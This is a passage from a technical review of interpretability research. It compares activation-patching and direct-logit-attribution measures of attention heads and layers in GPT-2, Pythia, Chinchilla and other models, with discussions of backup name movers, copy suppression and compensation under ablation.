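This explains why Vig and colleagues found so little interaction between heads and the rest of GPT-2. Their sentences differed in one pronoun, so both changes were small. It also makes some standard test models unrepresentative. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. These transformers keep each variable in its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above $10^{-5}$ for any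 pair of component and input. A method that works on these models could still fail on a trained one.

### Rankings under noising and denoising

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of each model by average NIE and again by average PIE. The table gives the rank correlations for GPT-2 small.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
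| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names swap roles | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Prompts from Vig and colleagues' task | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The first year ends in "01" | 0.513 |
| IOI | Unrelated names replace all the names, so none repeats | 0.509 |

In larger models, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

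These figures are low partly because most heads have effects near zero on IOI, so tiny differences decide their ranks. The results for individual heads are stronger evidence. The next table gives average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt. Ranks run from 1 (most helpful) to 144 (most harmful).

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
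|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
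| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The name mover L9H9 restores more of the behaviour than any other head when the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt. Replacing its output in the clean run, known as noising, lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Noising gives the wrong sign for L9H6, another name mover that copies the correct name, because replacing its output raises the logit difference by 0.473. Ranking heads by ablation score alone would place L9H6 among the three most harmful heads in the model.

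Noising also ranks the backup name movers too low. Wang and colleagues described four of the eight as behaving like name movers. These four have PIE ranks between 4 and 12 but NIE ranks between 15 and 128.

Ranking by PIE also misses most of the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. All nine are in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE. These heads help the model detect that a name occurs twice. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so when one of these heads is restored, the rest of the mechanism still has no repetition to detect.

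Choosing prompts that keep the interaction small can reduce the disagreement, but it can also hide part of the circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used corrupted prompts in which the names only swap roles, the two rankings nearly matched. But all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26, including L5H5, which had been second by NIE. The averages also conceal how much the PIE varies across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, its standard deviation was larger than its average size.

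### Interactions between heads

The INT describes one head's interaction with the bypass as a whole. When a researcher ablates several heads together, the heads can also interact with one another. For two components A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a cross-interaction as what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the separate ones:

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A, B) = \mathrm{NIE}(A, B) - \mathrm{NIE}(A) - \mathrm{NIE}(B)$$

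The interaction between components A and B equals the change in A's natural indirect effect (NIE) once B is already ablated, and vice versa. Larger sets have an interaction term for every pair, every group of three, and so on. The 26 heads of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit have more than 67 million such terms, so their separate scores may be a poor guide to the effect of ablating them together.

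On the Greater-Than task, for example, ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops. Each layer mattered more when the other was ablated, so their functions seem to overlap.

The cross-interactions also test whether a negative INT identifies a backup head. If a head takes over from the name movers, its NIE should grow when they are ablated. The table gives the results for seven of the eight backup name movers.

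| Head | INT | Change in NIE when all three name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | −0.368 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | −0.146 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | −0.100 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 | −0.132 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | +0.260 |
| L11H9 | +0.015 | +0.066 |
| L11H2 | +0.002 | +0.596 |

The first three heads have clearly negative interactions, but their effects hardly change when the name movers are removed. The effect of L11H2 changes most, from −0.36 to +0.24, although its INT is close to zero. A negative INT therefore does not show that a head is a backup for the name movers. The result for the first three heads need not contradict Wang and colleagues, who chose the backup heads by the size of their direct effects after removing the name movers, without requiring those effects to have grown. The NIE also differs from a direct effect because it includes the responses of later components.

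The other groups depend on one another in ways that match their known roles. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head have negative cross-interactions. The S-inhibition heads rely on signal from the other heads, so ablating one member of a pair reduces the other's effect. The negative name movers also do less harm when an S-inhibition head is ablated. For example, ablating L8H6 halves their NIEs, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41.

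The largest interaction is between the circuit and the rest of the model. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when it is intact, and ablating them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. After the circuit was ablated, they pushed the output towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raised the logit difference by about 1.08.

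### How these effects relate to direct logit attribution

The PIE includes later components' responses to the patched output, so it differs from the component's direct effect on the logits, which direct logit attribution measures. "Pure" means only that the PIE excludes the input's effect through the bypass.

The S-inhibition heads, for example, contribute little directly to the answer, but they had a large denoising effect when patched together in Zhang and Nanda's word-swap experiment.

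The earlier formula for the ablation score makes the relation exact. Let $D$ be the component's direct logit attribution on the clean prompt minus its attribution on the corrupted one, both calculated with the scale from the clean run. Inserting one output in place of the other changes the direct contribution by $D$ whichever prompt the rest of the model runs on. Everything else again goes into a remainder $R$, which can differ between the two prompts:

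$$\mathrm{NIE} = D + R_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = D + R_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \mathrm{INT} = R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The direct part is the same in the NIE and the PIE and cancels in their difference, so the interaction (INT) comes entirely from later components and the final normalisation. A negative INT is therefore not the same as compensation for an ablation. L9H9 has an NIE of about 0.3 and a PIE of about 2.6. If its direct score $D$ were 2.6, later components and the normalisation scale would be offsetting most of the head's direct effect in the clean run. If $D$ were 0.3, there would be no compensation in the clean run, and later components would be amplifying the head's output in the corrupted run. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing $D$.

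### Whether to remove the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions instead of trying to eliminate them. Ranking by PIE removes the INT from each score but misses the heads that detect the repeated name. Methods guaranteed to control for all interactions would have to search through combinations of components, which is infeasible for current models. A large INT also indicates that a head's measured importance depends on the prompts, and its sign, together with the PIE, partly separates the functional groups of the IOI circuit. Epidemiologists already study interactions for their own sake. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote a stomach infection in younger people and protect older people from it, so an average effect would have been misleading.

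Although the NIE can be written as the PIE plus an interaction (INT), this doesn't mean that the interaction distorts noising and not denoising, because the labels "clean" and "corrupted" are a choice. If one swaps the labels, the NIE and the PIE trade places and change sign, while the INT stays the same. Noising correctly measures what would happen if a component's output changed in the clean run, which is usually what someone who ablates a component wants to know. The result should not be treated as a fixed property of the component.

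Interactions are also probably easier to interpret on the IOI task than on other tasks. Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into groups by ablating them in combination, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check the patterns they found against known roles. They caution that when a function is spread over many components, the interactions would be mixtures that are hard to interpret. They expect such measurements to guide, but not replace, a search through combinations of components.

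## How far the two measures disagree in trained models

Most of the detailed results come from GPT-2 small on a few artificial tasks, where researchers already knew roughly what the heads do. Two studies measured the gap more broadly. McGrath and colleagues scored every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, and Rushing and Nanda scored individual heads on ordinary text. Several papers from 2026 also applied both measures to the same components, with results ranging from close agreement to no agreement.

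### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues tested Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model trained without dropout, on 1,209 prompts that it could answer correctly. The prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements that other researchers had built to test ways of editing a model's knowledge. Each prompt, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", gives a subject and a relation and stops before the answer.

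For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues calculated both scores for all 64 attention and MLP layers at the last position. Both scores measured the effect on the centred logit of the token that the model ranked first. For the ablation score, they replaced each layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts in the collection.

The two scores correlated poorly except in the late layers. McGrath and colleagues plot the correlations but do not give their numerical values. The way the scores disagreed also varied with layer depth.

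| Depth | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Almost none | Large |
| Middle layers | Clear, but later layers offset most of it | Much smaller than the direct effect |
| Last layers | The only effect of any size | Close to the direct effect, since few layers remain to respond |

McGrath and colleagues also state that the unembedding score was higher than the ablation score for most prompts and layers. This comparison is hard to interpret because their formula gives a helpful layer a negative ablation score, which is lower than any positive unembedding score. The comparison supports their argument only if they first reversed the sign of the ablation score.

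Their analysis of compensation is firmer evidence. For each layer, they fitted a straight line across prompts relating the compensatory effect (the total change in later layers' direct contributions) to the ablated layer's direct effect. Past layer 13, the slope was always below 1, so later layers offset only part of the direct loss. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the loss. If the final scale stayed fixed, removing a layer that directly added 1 to the answer's logit would therefore lower that logit by about 0.3.

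The line fitted best at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. This figure measures how predictable the response was, so a response that always restored exactly 10% of the loss would score 100%. How well the two importance scores agree also depends on the slope. By the earlier formula for how compensation affects correlation, and ignoring the scale, the scores at layer 23 would correlate at about 0.82 if the slope there were 0.7, but only about 0.35 if it were 0.9.

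McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that whole layers are probably too coarse a unit. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small, for example, contains one of the three name movers for the IOI task, one of the two negative name movers and four of the eight backup name movers. The direct scores of the name mover and the negative name mover partly cancel in the layer's total, and ablating the layer removes four possible backups along with the name mover. Whole-layer results therefore can't show how much the model would compensate for the loss of a single head.

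### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic and that ablating single heads would give cleaner results. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, its training data, and ablated each head by replacing its output with one from unrelated text. They measured the logit of the token that came next in the text, which is not always the token with the highest logit.

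For many of the heads, ablation lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect, averaged over all these tokens. This held even in the last layer, where only the final normalisation could compensate, because Pythia-1B runs each attention layer in parallel with the same layer's MLP. The compensation was incomplete, since ablating most of these heads still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount.

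Results were similar in the later layers of other models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For this comparison, Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect. They did this to avoid measuring mostly noise, since a head typically has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens.

Selecting tokens this way can create a gap between the two scores through regression to the mean. Suppose the direct and ablation scores vary equally across tokens and have a correlation of 0.5. On tokens where the direct score is 4 above its average, the ablation score will typically be only 2 above its own average, which looks like compensation. On tokens where the ablation score is 4 above average, the direct score will typically be only 2 above, which looks as if later components amplify the head's output. The gap on the selected tokens is real, but its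 direction may depend on which score was used to select them. The Pythia-1B average avoids this problem because it includes all tokens.

The result also varies widely between tokens, which averages hide. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. For L22H11 and L20H6, the drop caused by ablation was smaller on average than the direct effect, but individual tokens were widely scattered. On some tokens, later changes in the model offset far less than the direct effect, while on others they offset more than all of it, so the model predicted the right token better without the head. For L23H1 and L20H14, the two scores had no clear relationship, although L20H14 has a substantial direct effect. Ablating heads instead of layers therefore did not solve the problem that McGrath and colleagues had found.

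Because of this variation, heads have no equivalent of the 70% figure. Rushing and Nanda write that their results rule out a simple rule in which later components offset 70% of every late head's direct effect. Dividing by the direct effect also gives extreme values when that effect is close to zero, as it is on most tokens. If a head adds 0.02 to a logit and removing it raises the logit by 0.1, later changes have offset 600% of its direct effect. When Rushing and Nanda calculated such percentages, they used only tokens with high direct effects and limited each value to between 0 and 100%, and they note that these choices strongly affected the averages.

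### Where the rankings agree

Compensation can be large without changing which components rank highest. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they may stay at the top even when their measured effect shrinks a lot. For example, suppose three heads have direct scores of 4, 1 and 0.1, and later components offset 70% of the first head's effect and none of the others'. The ablation scores are then 1.2, 1 and 0.1, in the same order. If later components offset 80%, the first head would fall to 0.8 and rank second. Rushing and Nanda accept that researchers may misclassify borderline components when compensation varies greatly between components.

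The October 2026 study of evidence effects by Li and colleagues found that the two measures agreed closely. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, a mixture of Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As, and they measured the logit difference between the answers "various" and "successful". Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changed this difference, and they calculated how much the direct score of each head in Pythia-410M changed as well. They then sampled 500 sets of heads, added up the direct changes in each set, and compared this sum with how much of the change in the model's output disappeared when they zeroed the whole set.

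The last two columns of the table come from a separate test, which compared zeroing the heads with the largest direct changes to zeroing the same number of random heads from matching layers.

| Order of the symbols | Correlation over 500 sets | Rank correlation | Heads zeroed in separate test | Effect removed, largest direct changes | Effect removed, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.923 | 0.941 | 1 | 92.0% | 2.0% |
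| Cs first | 0.875 | 0.899 | 12 | 70.4% | 4.3% |
| Alternating | 0.908 | 0.927 | 3 | 93.4% | 6.1% |
| Random order | 0.841 | 0.865 | About 7 | 89.5% | 6.9% |

When Li and colleagues replaced the outputs with averages from the other count instead of zeros, the correlations were somewhat lower, ranging from 0.755 to 0.884.

Parts of this design favour agreement. Comparing two counts cancels anything a head writes equally under both, such as a constant push towards one answer. The correlations are for sets of heads, so irregularities in single heads can average out. A few strong heads could produce much of the correlation, since any set containing one would tend to have both a large sum and a large effect. When the Bs came first, for instance, a single head removed 92% of the effect. Three of the four orderings allow only one prompt for each count, so each of these correlations describes the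 model's behaviour on just two prompts. Li and colleagues caution that a high correlation does not guarantee a correct ranking.

They also compared ways of selecting heads, using a score that combined how much of the effect disappeared under ablation with how well patching reproduced it. In every ordering, the heads with the largest direct changes scored slightly higher than heads chosen by patching them one at a time. But the patching method could only choose from the 192 heads with the largest direct changes, which is half the heads in the model. It might have left out heads that act almost entirely through other heads, like the S-inhibition heads in the IOI task. The study gives good evidence that heads with large direct changes matter on this task, but little evidence about whether heads with small ones do.

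### Where they disagree

*reward-lens* (2026) found much weaker agreement in reward models, which score a whole response with one number instead of predicting the next token. The equivalent of unembedding in these models is projecting a component's output onto the direction that determines the reward. The researchers compared this direct score with the effect of patching for each of 64 attention and MLP layers. On helpfulness in the Skywork model, late MLP layers had the highest direct scores but almost no patching effect, while early layers had the largest patching effects and unremarkable direct scores. On correctness in another model, ArmoRM, the sizes of the direct scores and patching effects had a correlation of 0.42 but a rank correlation of only 0.125, because a single extreme component can dominate the ordinary correlation.

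The early layers resemble those of Chinchilla 7B, but the late MLP layers do not. Few components come after these late layers to compensate for them, so the reference value more likely explains the difference. A layer that pushes the reward by a similar amount on both responses in a pair would show this pattern. The study used only one pair of responses per quality tested, so the exact correlations may not generalise.

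*Characterize Then Distill* (2026), which scored 1,600 heads, found no agreement between the measures. In a self-test, direct logit attribution was uncorrelated with the exact effect of replacing a head's output with its average. In the full run, it had a median correlation of −0.32 with a faster, gradient-based estimate of that effect. The self-test result is more informative. As the paper defines the estimate, a helpful head has a negative value but a positive direct score, so a negative correlation would indicate partial agreement unless the researchers reversed one of the signs. The estimate could also be rough; one version, which had a coding error that cut every path through later attention layers, had a correlation of only 0.36 with the exact effect. Some of the disagreement in the self-test may also come from the reference value.

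Heads with large direct scores can also differ greatly in how much ablating them reduces performance. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) studied how models find an answer in a long text when the question does not repeat the wording of the relevant sentence. The researchers ranked heads by how much of their contribution to the answer's logit came from that sentence rather than from the rest of the text. Replacing the top heads' outputs with averages sharply reduced performance. The bottom heads also contributed strongly to the answer's logit, but mostly from other parts of the text. Ablating them did no more damage than ablating random heads.

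This result does not show that later components compensated for the bottom heads. The researchers measured how much the model's written answer overlapped with the correct one, and a fall in the answer's logit affects this measure only if it changes the words the model writes. The reference value could also explain the result, if the bottom heads contribute about the same amount on every text.

Errors in the ablation code can also create a gap. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on a copying task. The ranking barely changed between two separate sets of data (rank correlation 0.974), so unstable ablation scores would not explain a low correlation with direct scores on this task. But a natural way to write the code zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together. Scores from this faulty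 version had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Comparing the faulty scores with direct logit attribution could therefore show almost total disagreement even without any compensation in the model.

Most of these results come from models that are small or old by 2026 standards. Li and colleagues also selected heads in a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, but the correlations they report are for Pythia-410M. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* covers models up to LLaMA-3-70B, although its interventions added a direction to the model's activations instead of ablating components. The logit lens identified an effective layer for this intervention in GPT-2, but in larger models its readings kept rising until the last layer, while the intervention worked best at an earlier layer. As models grew, the logit lens's ranking of heads also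 diverged further from those of trained lenses, though it still found the strongest heads. The gap between unembedding-based readings and interventions may therefore widen with scale, but adding a direction does not measure how much a model depends on a component's normal output.

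## Components that offset the loss of another

In a few models, researchers have traced compensation to particular later components. Some are attention heads that copy the answer when the heads that usually copy it are ablated. Others are heads and neurons that lower the answer's logit before the ablation and lower it less afterward.

### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the first kind while checking whether they had missed any name movers in the IOI circuit, which has several heads of most types. They ablated all three known name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. No name repeats in such sentences, so the averages contain no information about the answer. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though the name movers have the largest positive direct effects of any heads in GPT-2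 small.

To find out what had compensated for the loss, Wang and colleagues repeated the search that had led them to the name movers. They path-patched each head to the logits again, this time with the name movers ablated. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. Of the two negative name movers, one still lowered the logit difference, but by less than before, and the other, L10H7, now raised it.

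Wang and colleagues excluded heads that already belonged to another group and kept eight with a direct effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave like name movers, two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends mainly to the second. The eight need not share a mechanism. The 5% figure also includes the change in the negative name movers, so it doesn't measure the contribution of these eight heads alone.

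Wang and colleagues suggested that training GPT-2 small with dropout had made it robust to missing components. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, since McGrath and colleagues saw a similar response to ablation in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout. In their illustrated examples, ablating one attention layer greatly increased attention layer 20's contribution to the answer but hardly changed the contributions of the other attention layers.

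McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied how backup heads in GPT-2 small respond to the loss of name movers in *Copy Suppression*. They multiplied the matrices that determine what a name mover writes by the matrices that determine where a later head attends, and examined the result for 141 names. When a name mover copies a name, the backup heads attend less to that name. Removing the name movers removes this effect, so the backup heads attend more to the answer and copy it.

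No one has yet identified the signal that keeps the backup heads away from the answer. McDougall and colleagues tested one candidate, the part of the name movers' output that points along the answer's unembedding vector, which shows that the answer has already been predicted. When they ablated the name movers and passed on to the later heads only the part of the resulting change perpendicular to this vector, most backup heads responded almost as strongly as they did to the full change. Direct logit attribution would not detect what these heads react to, because that signal adds nothing to the answer's logit.

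### Copy suppression

The negative name movers offset the ablation in a different way. McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that it has one main job, which they call copy suppression. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends from the last position back to the earlier "love", because its query depends on what the stream currently predicts.
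3. It writes against "love", which lowers that token's logit and leaves more probability for "war".

The evidence comes partly from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that L10H7 lowers most when it attends to that token. When McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, the head matched it most strongly to the same token in 95.7% of cases. When they removed everything the head does except these two operations, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence.

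On the IOI task, the name movers supply the prediction that the negative name movers suppress, so ablating the name movers leaves much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this link by changing only what the negative name movers receive from the name movers. The two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, then attended about equally to both names, with remaining differences in attention weight of 0.08 and 0.0006 respectively.

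The weaker suppression offsets part of the loss, although no head has taken over the name movers' function. The suppressing heads can restore at most what they subtracted in the clean run, unless they start to contribute positively to the answer, as L10H7 did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

To estimate how much of the compensation comes from suppression, McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's direct contribution before and after ablating name movers. If $x_c$ is head *c*'s contribution before and $y_c$ its contribution after, its share of the response is

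$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the net change in the heads' contributions after the ablation. Heads that contribute less after the ablation reduce this total, which makes the other heads' shares larger. The calculation also counts only the heads' response as compensation and leaves out the final normalisation.

Suppressing heads can also compensate for one another. If L10H7 is missing, the model still predicts the copied token strongly when L11H10 acts in the next layer, so L11H10 suppresses it more. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the path through L11H10 explains up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss. Because this compensation lowers the token's logit, L10H7 will look less harmful to the answer under ablation than by its direct score.

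The IOI task makes these heads look harmful because the copied name is always the right answer. On ordinary text, the copied token is often wrong, and L10H7 lowers the model's loss on average. Removing its direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know why such heads form, but they suggest that the heads may reduce overconfidence or correct crude copying by earlier heads.

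### Erasure by late MLP layers

McGrath and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in the late MLP layers of Chinchilla 7B. In their examples, these layers strongly lowered the logit of the model's top token when an earlier attention layer had raised it. After they ablated the attention layer, the MLP layers' contributions varied from layer to layer in much the same way, but many were smaller. The researchers suggest that the MLP layers erase part of what the attention layer writes, but they call these first examples largely anecdotal.

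Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons that offset the loss of a component. They call it "anti-erasure" when removing a component also removes the later erasure of its output, as would happen with the early head that Janiak and colleagues studied.

They began by ablating L10H11 in Pythia-160M, a head just before the last MLP layer, on text from The Pile. They kept the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer compensated most and, for each token, picked the neuron whose contribution rose most. Most of these neurons lowered the correct token's logit, but lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised the logit, so scoring only the whole layer would have hidden the neurons that lowered it.

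The way the neurons were chosen may explain part of this result. Picking the neuron with the largest rise out of 3,072 favours neurons that started low, even if their change has little to do with erasing the head's output. A stricter test would use one set of replacement outputs to choose the neurons and another to measure them.

Rushing and Nanda also examined how concentrated the compensation is among neurons. They ablated one head in each of four models, on the 2% of tokens where that head had its highest direct effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of head L30H8's direct effect on over 40% of these tokens. A few neurons could often account for most of the layer's net compensation.

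Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer changed negligibly, while the other 40% had small changes that mostly cancelled out but were substantial in total. The increases in the neurons that rose most can therefore add up to more than 100% of the layer's compensation. In Llama-7B, only the neuron that compensated most typically had a negative contribution on the clean run, so erasure explains less of the response there than in the other three models.

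The neurons that compensate also vary with the text. For L10H11, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of tokens. Researchers therefore can't expect a short list of erasing neurons for a head to hold on new prompts.

### Splitting the gap exactly

These studies each followed one mechanism. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured all the mechanisms in the same runs, using the identity that divides the total effect into changes in direct contributions. They were interested in compressed models, where damage to some components may not show up in a benchmark score if others compensate for it.

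They worked with IOI prompts and began by finding "retrieval heads", a group chosen mainly for attending to the correct name when the model predicts it. They ranked these heads by direct logit attribution and zeroed them from the top down, at every position in the text. A separate set of suppressing heads, which they identified with McDougall and colleagues' weight tests, stayed in place. The fall in the logit difference is then

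$$H = D - R - B - N$$

*D* is the direct contribution lost from the zeroed heads. *R* is released suppression, or how much less the suppressing heads subtract than before. *B* is the backup response, the net change across all other heads and MLP layers, and *N* is the change due to the final normalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, the changes that followed zeroing the top ten heads restored 0.97 logits of the lost logit difference. The backup response supplied 0.51 logits and released suppression 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The suppressing heads subtracted only 0.41 logits on the clean run, 9% of the logit difference, so they had little more to release. As more heads were zeroed, the backup response grew to at least twice the released suppression. With the largest sets of heads zeroed, the average logit difference was still positive, although the direct loss alone would have made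 it negative.

Excluding normalisation, released suppression accounts for about 39% of the response to the ten-head ablation, the same as McDougall and colleagues' figure for GPT-2 small. The match is probably a coincidence, because the share fell to a third or less when twenty or more heads were ablated.

*B* is broader than its name suggests. It includes weaker suppressing heads that the weight tests missed and any component that worked worse because it relied on the zeroed heads.

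### Compensation in small and large models

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. The top ten heads contribute different amounts in each model, so the researchers interpolated between the numbers of heads they had zeroed to compare the models at an equal direct loss of 0.5 logits. Pythia-410M restored about 0.55 logits, which left its logit difference slightly larger than before the heads were zeroed. Pythia-12B's logit difference remained about 0.38 logits smaller.

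In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues tuned the ablations on one set of prompts to produce a loss of roughly 0.8 logits, then measured the results on 2,000 new prompts. The table gives the full breakdown, with the total restored as a share of the direct loss in the last column.

| Model | Direct loss | Released suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Fall in logit difference | Share restored |
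|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

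The three smaller models made up for more than the full loss, so on average they favoured the correct name slightly more with the heads zeroed than with them intact. The three larger models made up for less than half of it, so most of the decline in compensation happened between 1.4B and 2.8B parameters.

The mechanism also varied between models. In Pythia-410M, most of the compensation came from released suppression. In the 1B and 1.4B models, released suppression contributed almost nothing, and other attention heads made up for the entire loss. MLP layers had no effect or slightly added to the loss in the smaller models, but restored about a tenth of it in the larger ones. The measured share of compensation from suppression therefore applies only to the model in which it was measured, even within one family and on one task.

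Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models predict the answer too strongly in the middle layers and then correct this with suppression, while large models need less correction. The suppressing heads subtracted about 25% of the clean logit difference in Pythia-410M and only 5% in Pythia-12B. Logit-lens readings rose above their final value before falling in the four smaller models, but peaked at the last layer in the two largest.

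This account is tentative. When Gupta and colleagues scored the answer against the average of all other tokens instead of against the wrong name, the readings peaked at the last layer in every model. The account also doesn't explain the 1B and 1.4B models, which overshot, but almost none of their compensation came from released suppression. In four models, overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not show that one causes the other.

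The larger models have backup heads even though their backup response is small. Gupta and colleagues identified the heads whose contributions rose most after the ablation, then repeated the ablation while holding these heads at their clean outputs at the last position. In Pythia-12B, this made the logit difference fall by a further 0.30 logits, even though the net response of the attention heads outside the zeroed and suppressing sets was only 0.07. In the 2.8B model, the corresponding figures were 0.84 and 0.09.

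One possible reason is that some heads helped more after the ablation while others helped less, and these changes nearly cancelled. Covering 90% of the positive response took one head in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model, so larger models may have more room for cancellation. The researchers have not tested this explanation. Holding a head at its clean output also affects later components, so the extra loss need not equal the change in that head's own contribution.

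In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of selected later heads but left it in the residual stream for all other components. Suppressing heads in the Pythia models still suppressed less, as McDougall and colleagues' account predicts. Backup heads hardly responded, although they did respond to zeroing the retrieval heads completely. The backup response in these models therefore seems to depend on changes that reach the heads through other components, whereas McDougall and colleagues' weight analysis of GPT-2 small suggests that the name movers influence backup heads directly.

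### Quantisation and other model families

Zeroing a head is an extreme change, so Gupta and colleagues also tried quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. They reduced only the weights of selected retrieval heads to 4 bits. With ten heads quantised in Pythia-410M, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. They made the quantisation deliberately crude, so the size of the damage is not typical of a well-compressed model.

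With a better quantisation method, they aimed for a direct loss of about 0.5 logits in each model. Larger models again compensated less. The share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though not steadily. In OPT, a family of models from Meta, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

Pythia-410M restored only 45% of the loss from quantising heads, compared with 110% of a similar loss from zeroing them. Quantised heads keep running, so later components still receive much of their usual signal. Some of the compensation after zeroing may also be a reaction to the abnormal state of the residual stream. How much a model compensates depends on the kind of damage as well as on the model, so a figure from zero ablation shouldn't be applied to milder interventions.

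The zeroing results in OPT only partly agree with those in Pythia. At a direct loss of 0.5 logits, released suppression declined with model size and turned slightly negative in the 6.7-billion-parameter model, though other components in that model still compensated substantially. In Llama 3.1 8B, the only Llama model tested, the same three terms also accounted for the gap between direct loss and output.

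Gupta and colleagues also zeroed half of all eligible heads at once. When these included many of the top retrieval heads, the amount restored was positive but declined with size. With ordinary random selections, it varied around zero with no clear trend. The compensation may be weaker because removing so many heads also removes possible backups.

All these results come from a single task with a fixed set of sentence templates. The heads were ranked by direct score, so the zeroed ones are those with the most direct contribution to restore. The results therefore provide little evidence about how models respond to losing heads that work through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads. Each model size has only one training run, and the main comparison covers six sizes, so a chance difference between two runs could look like an effect of scale.

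### How common suppression is

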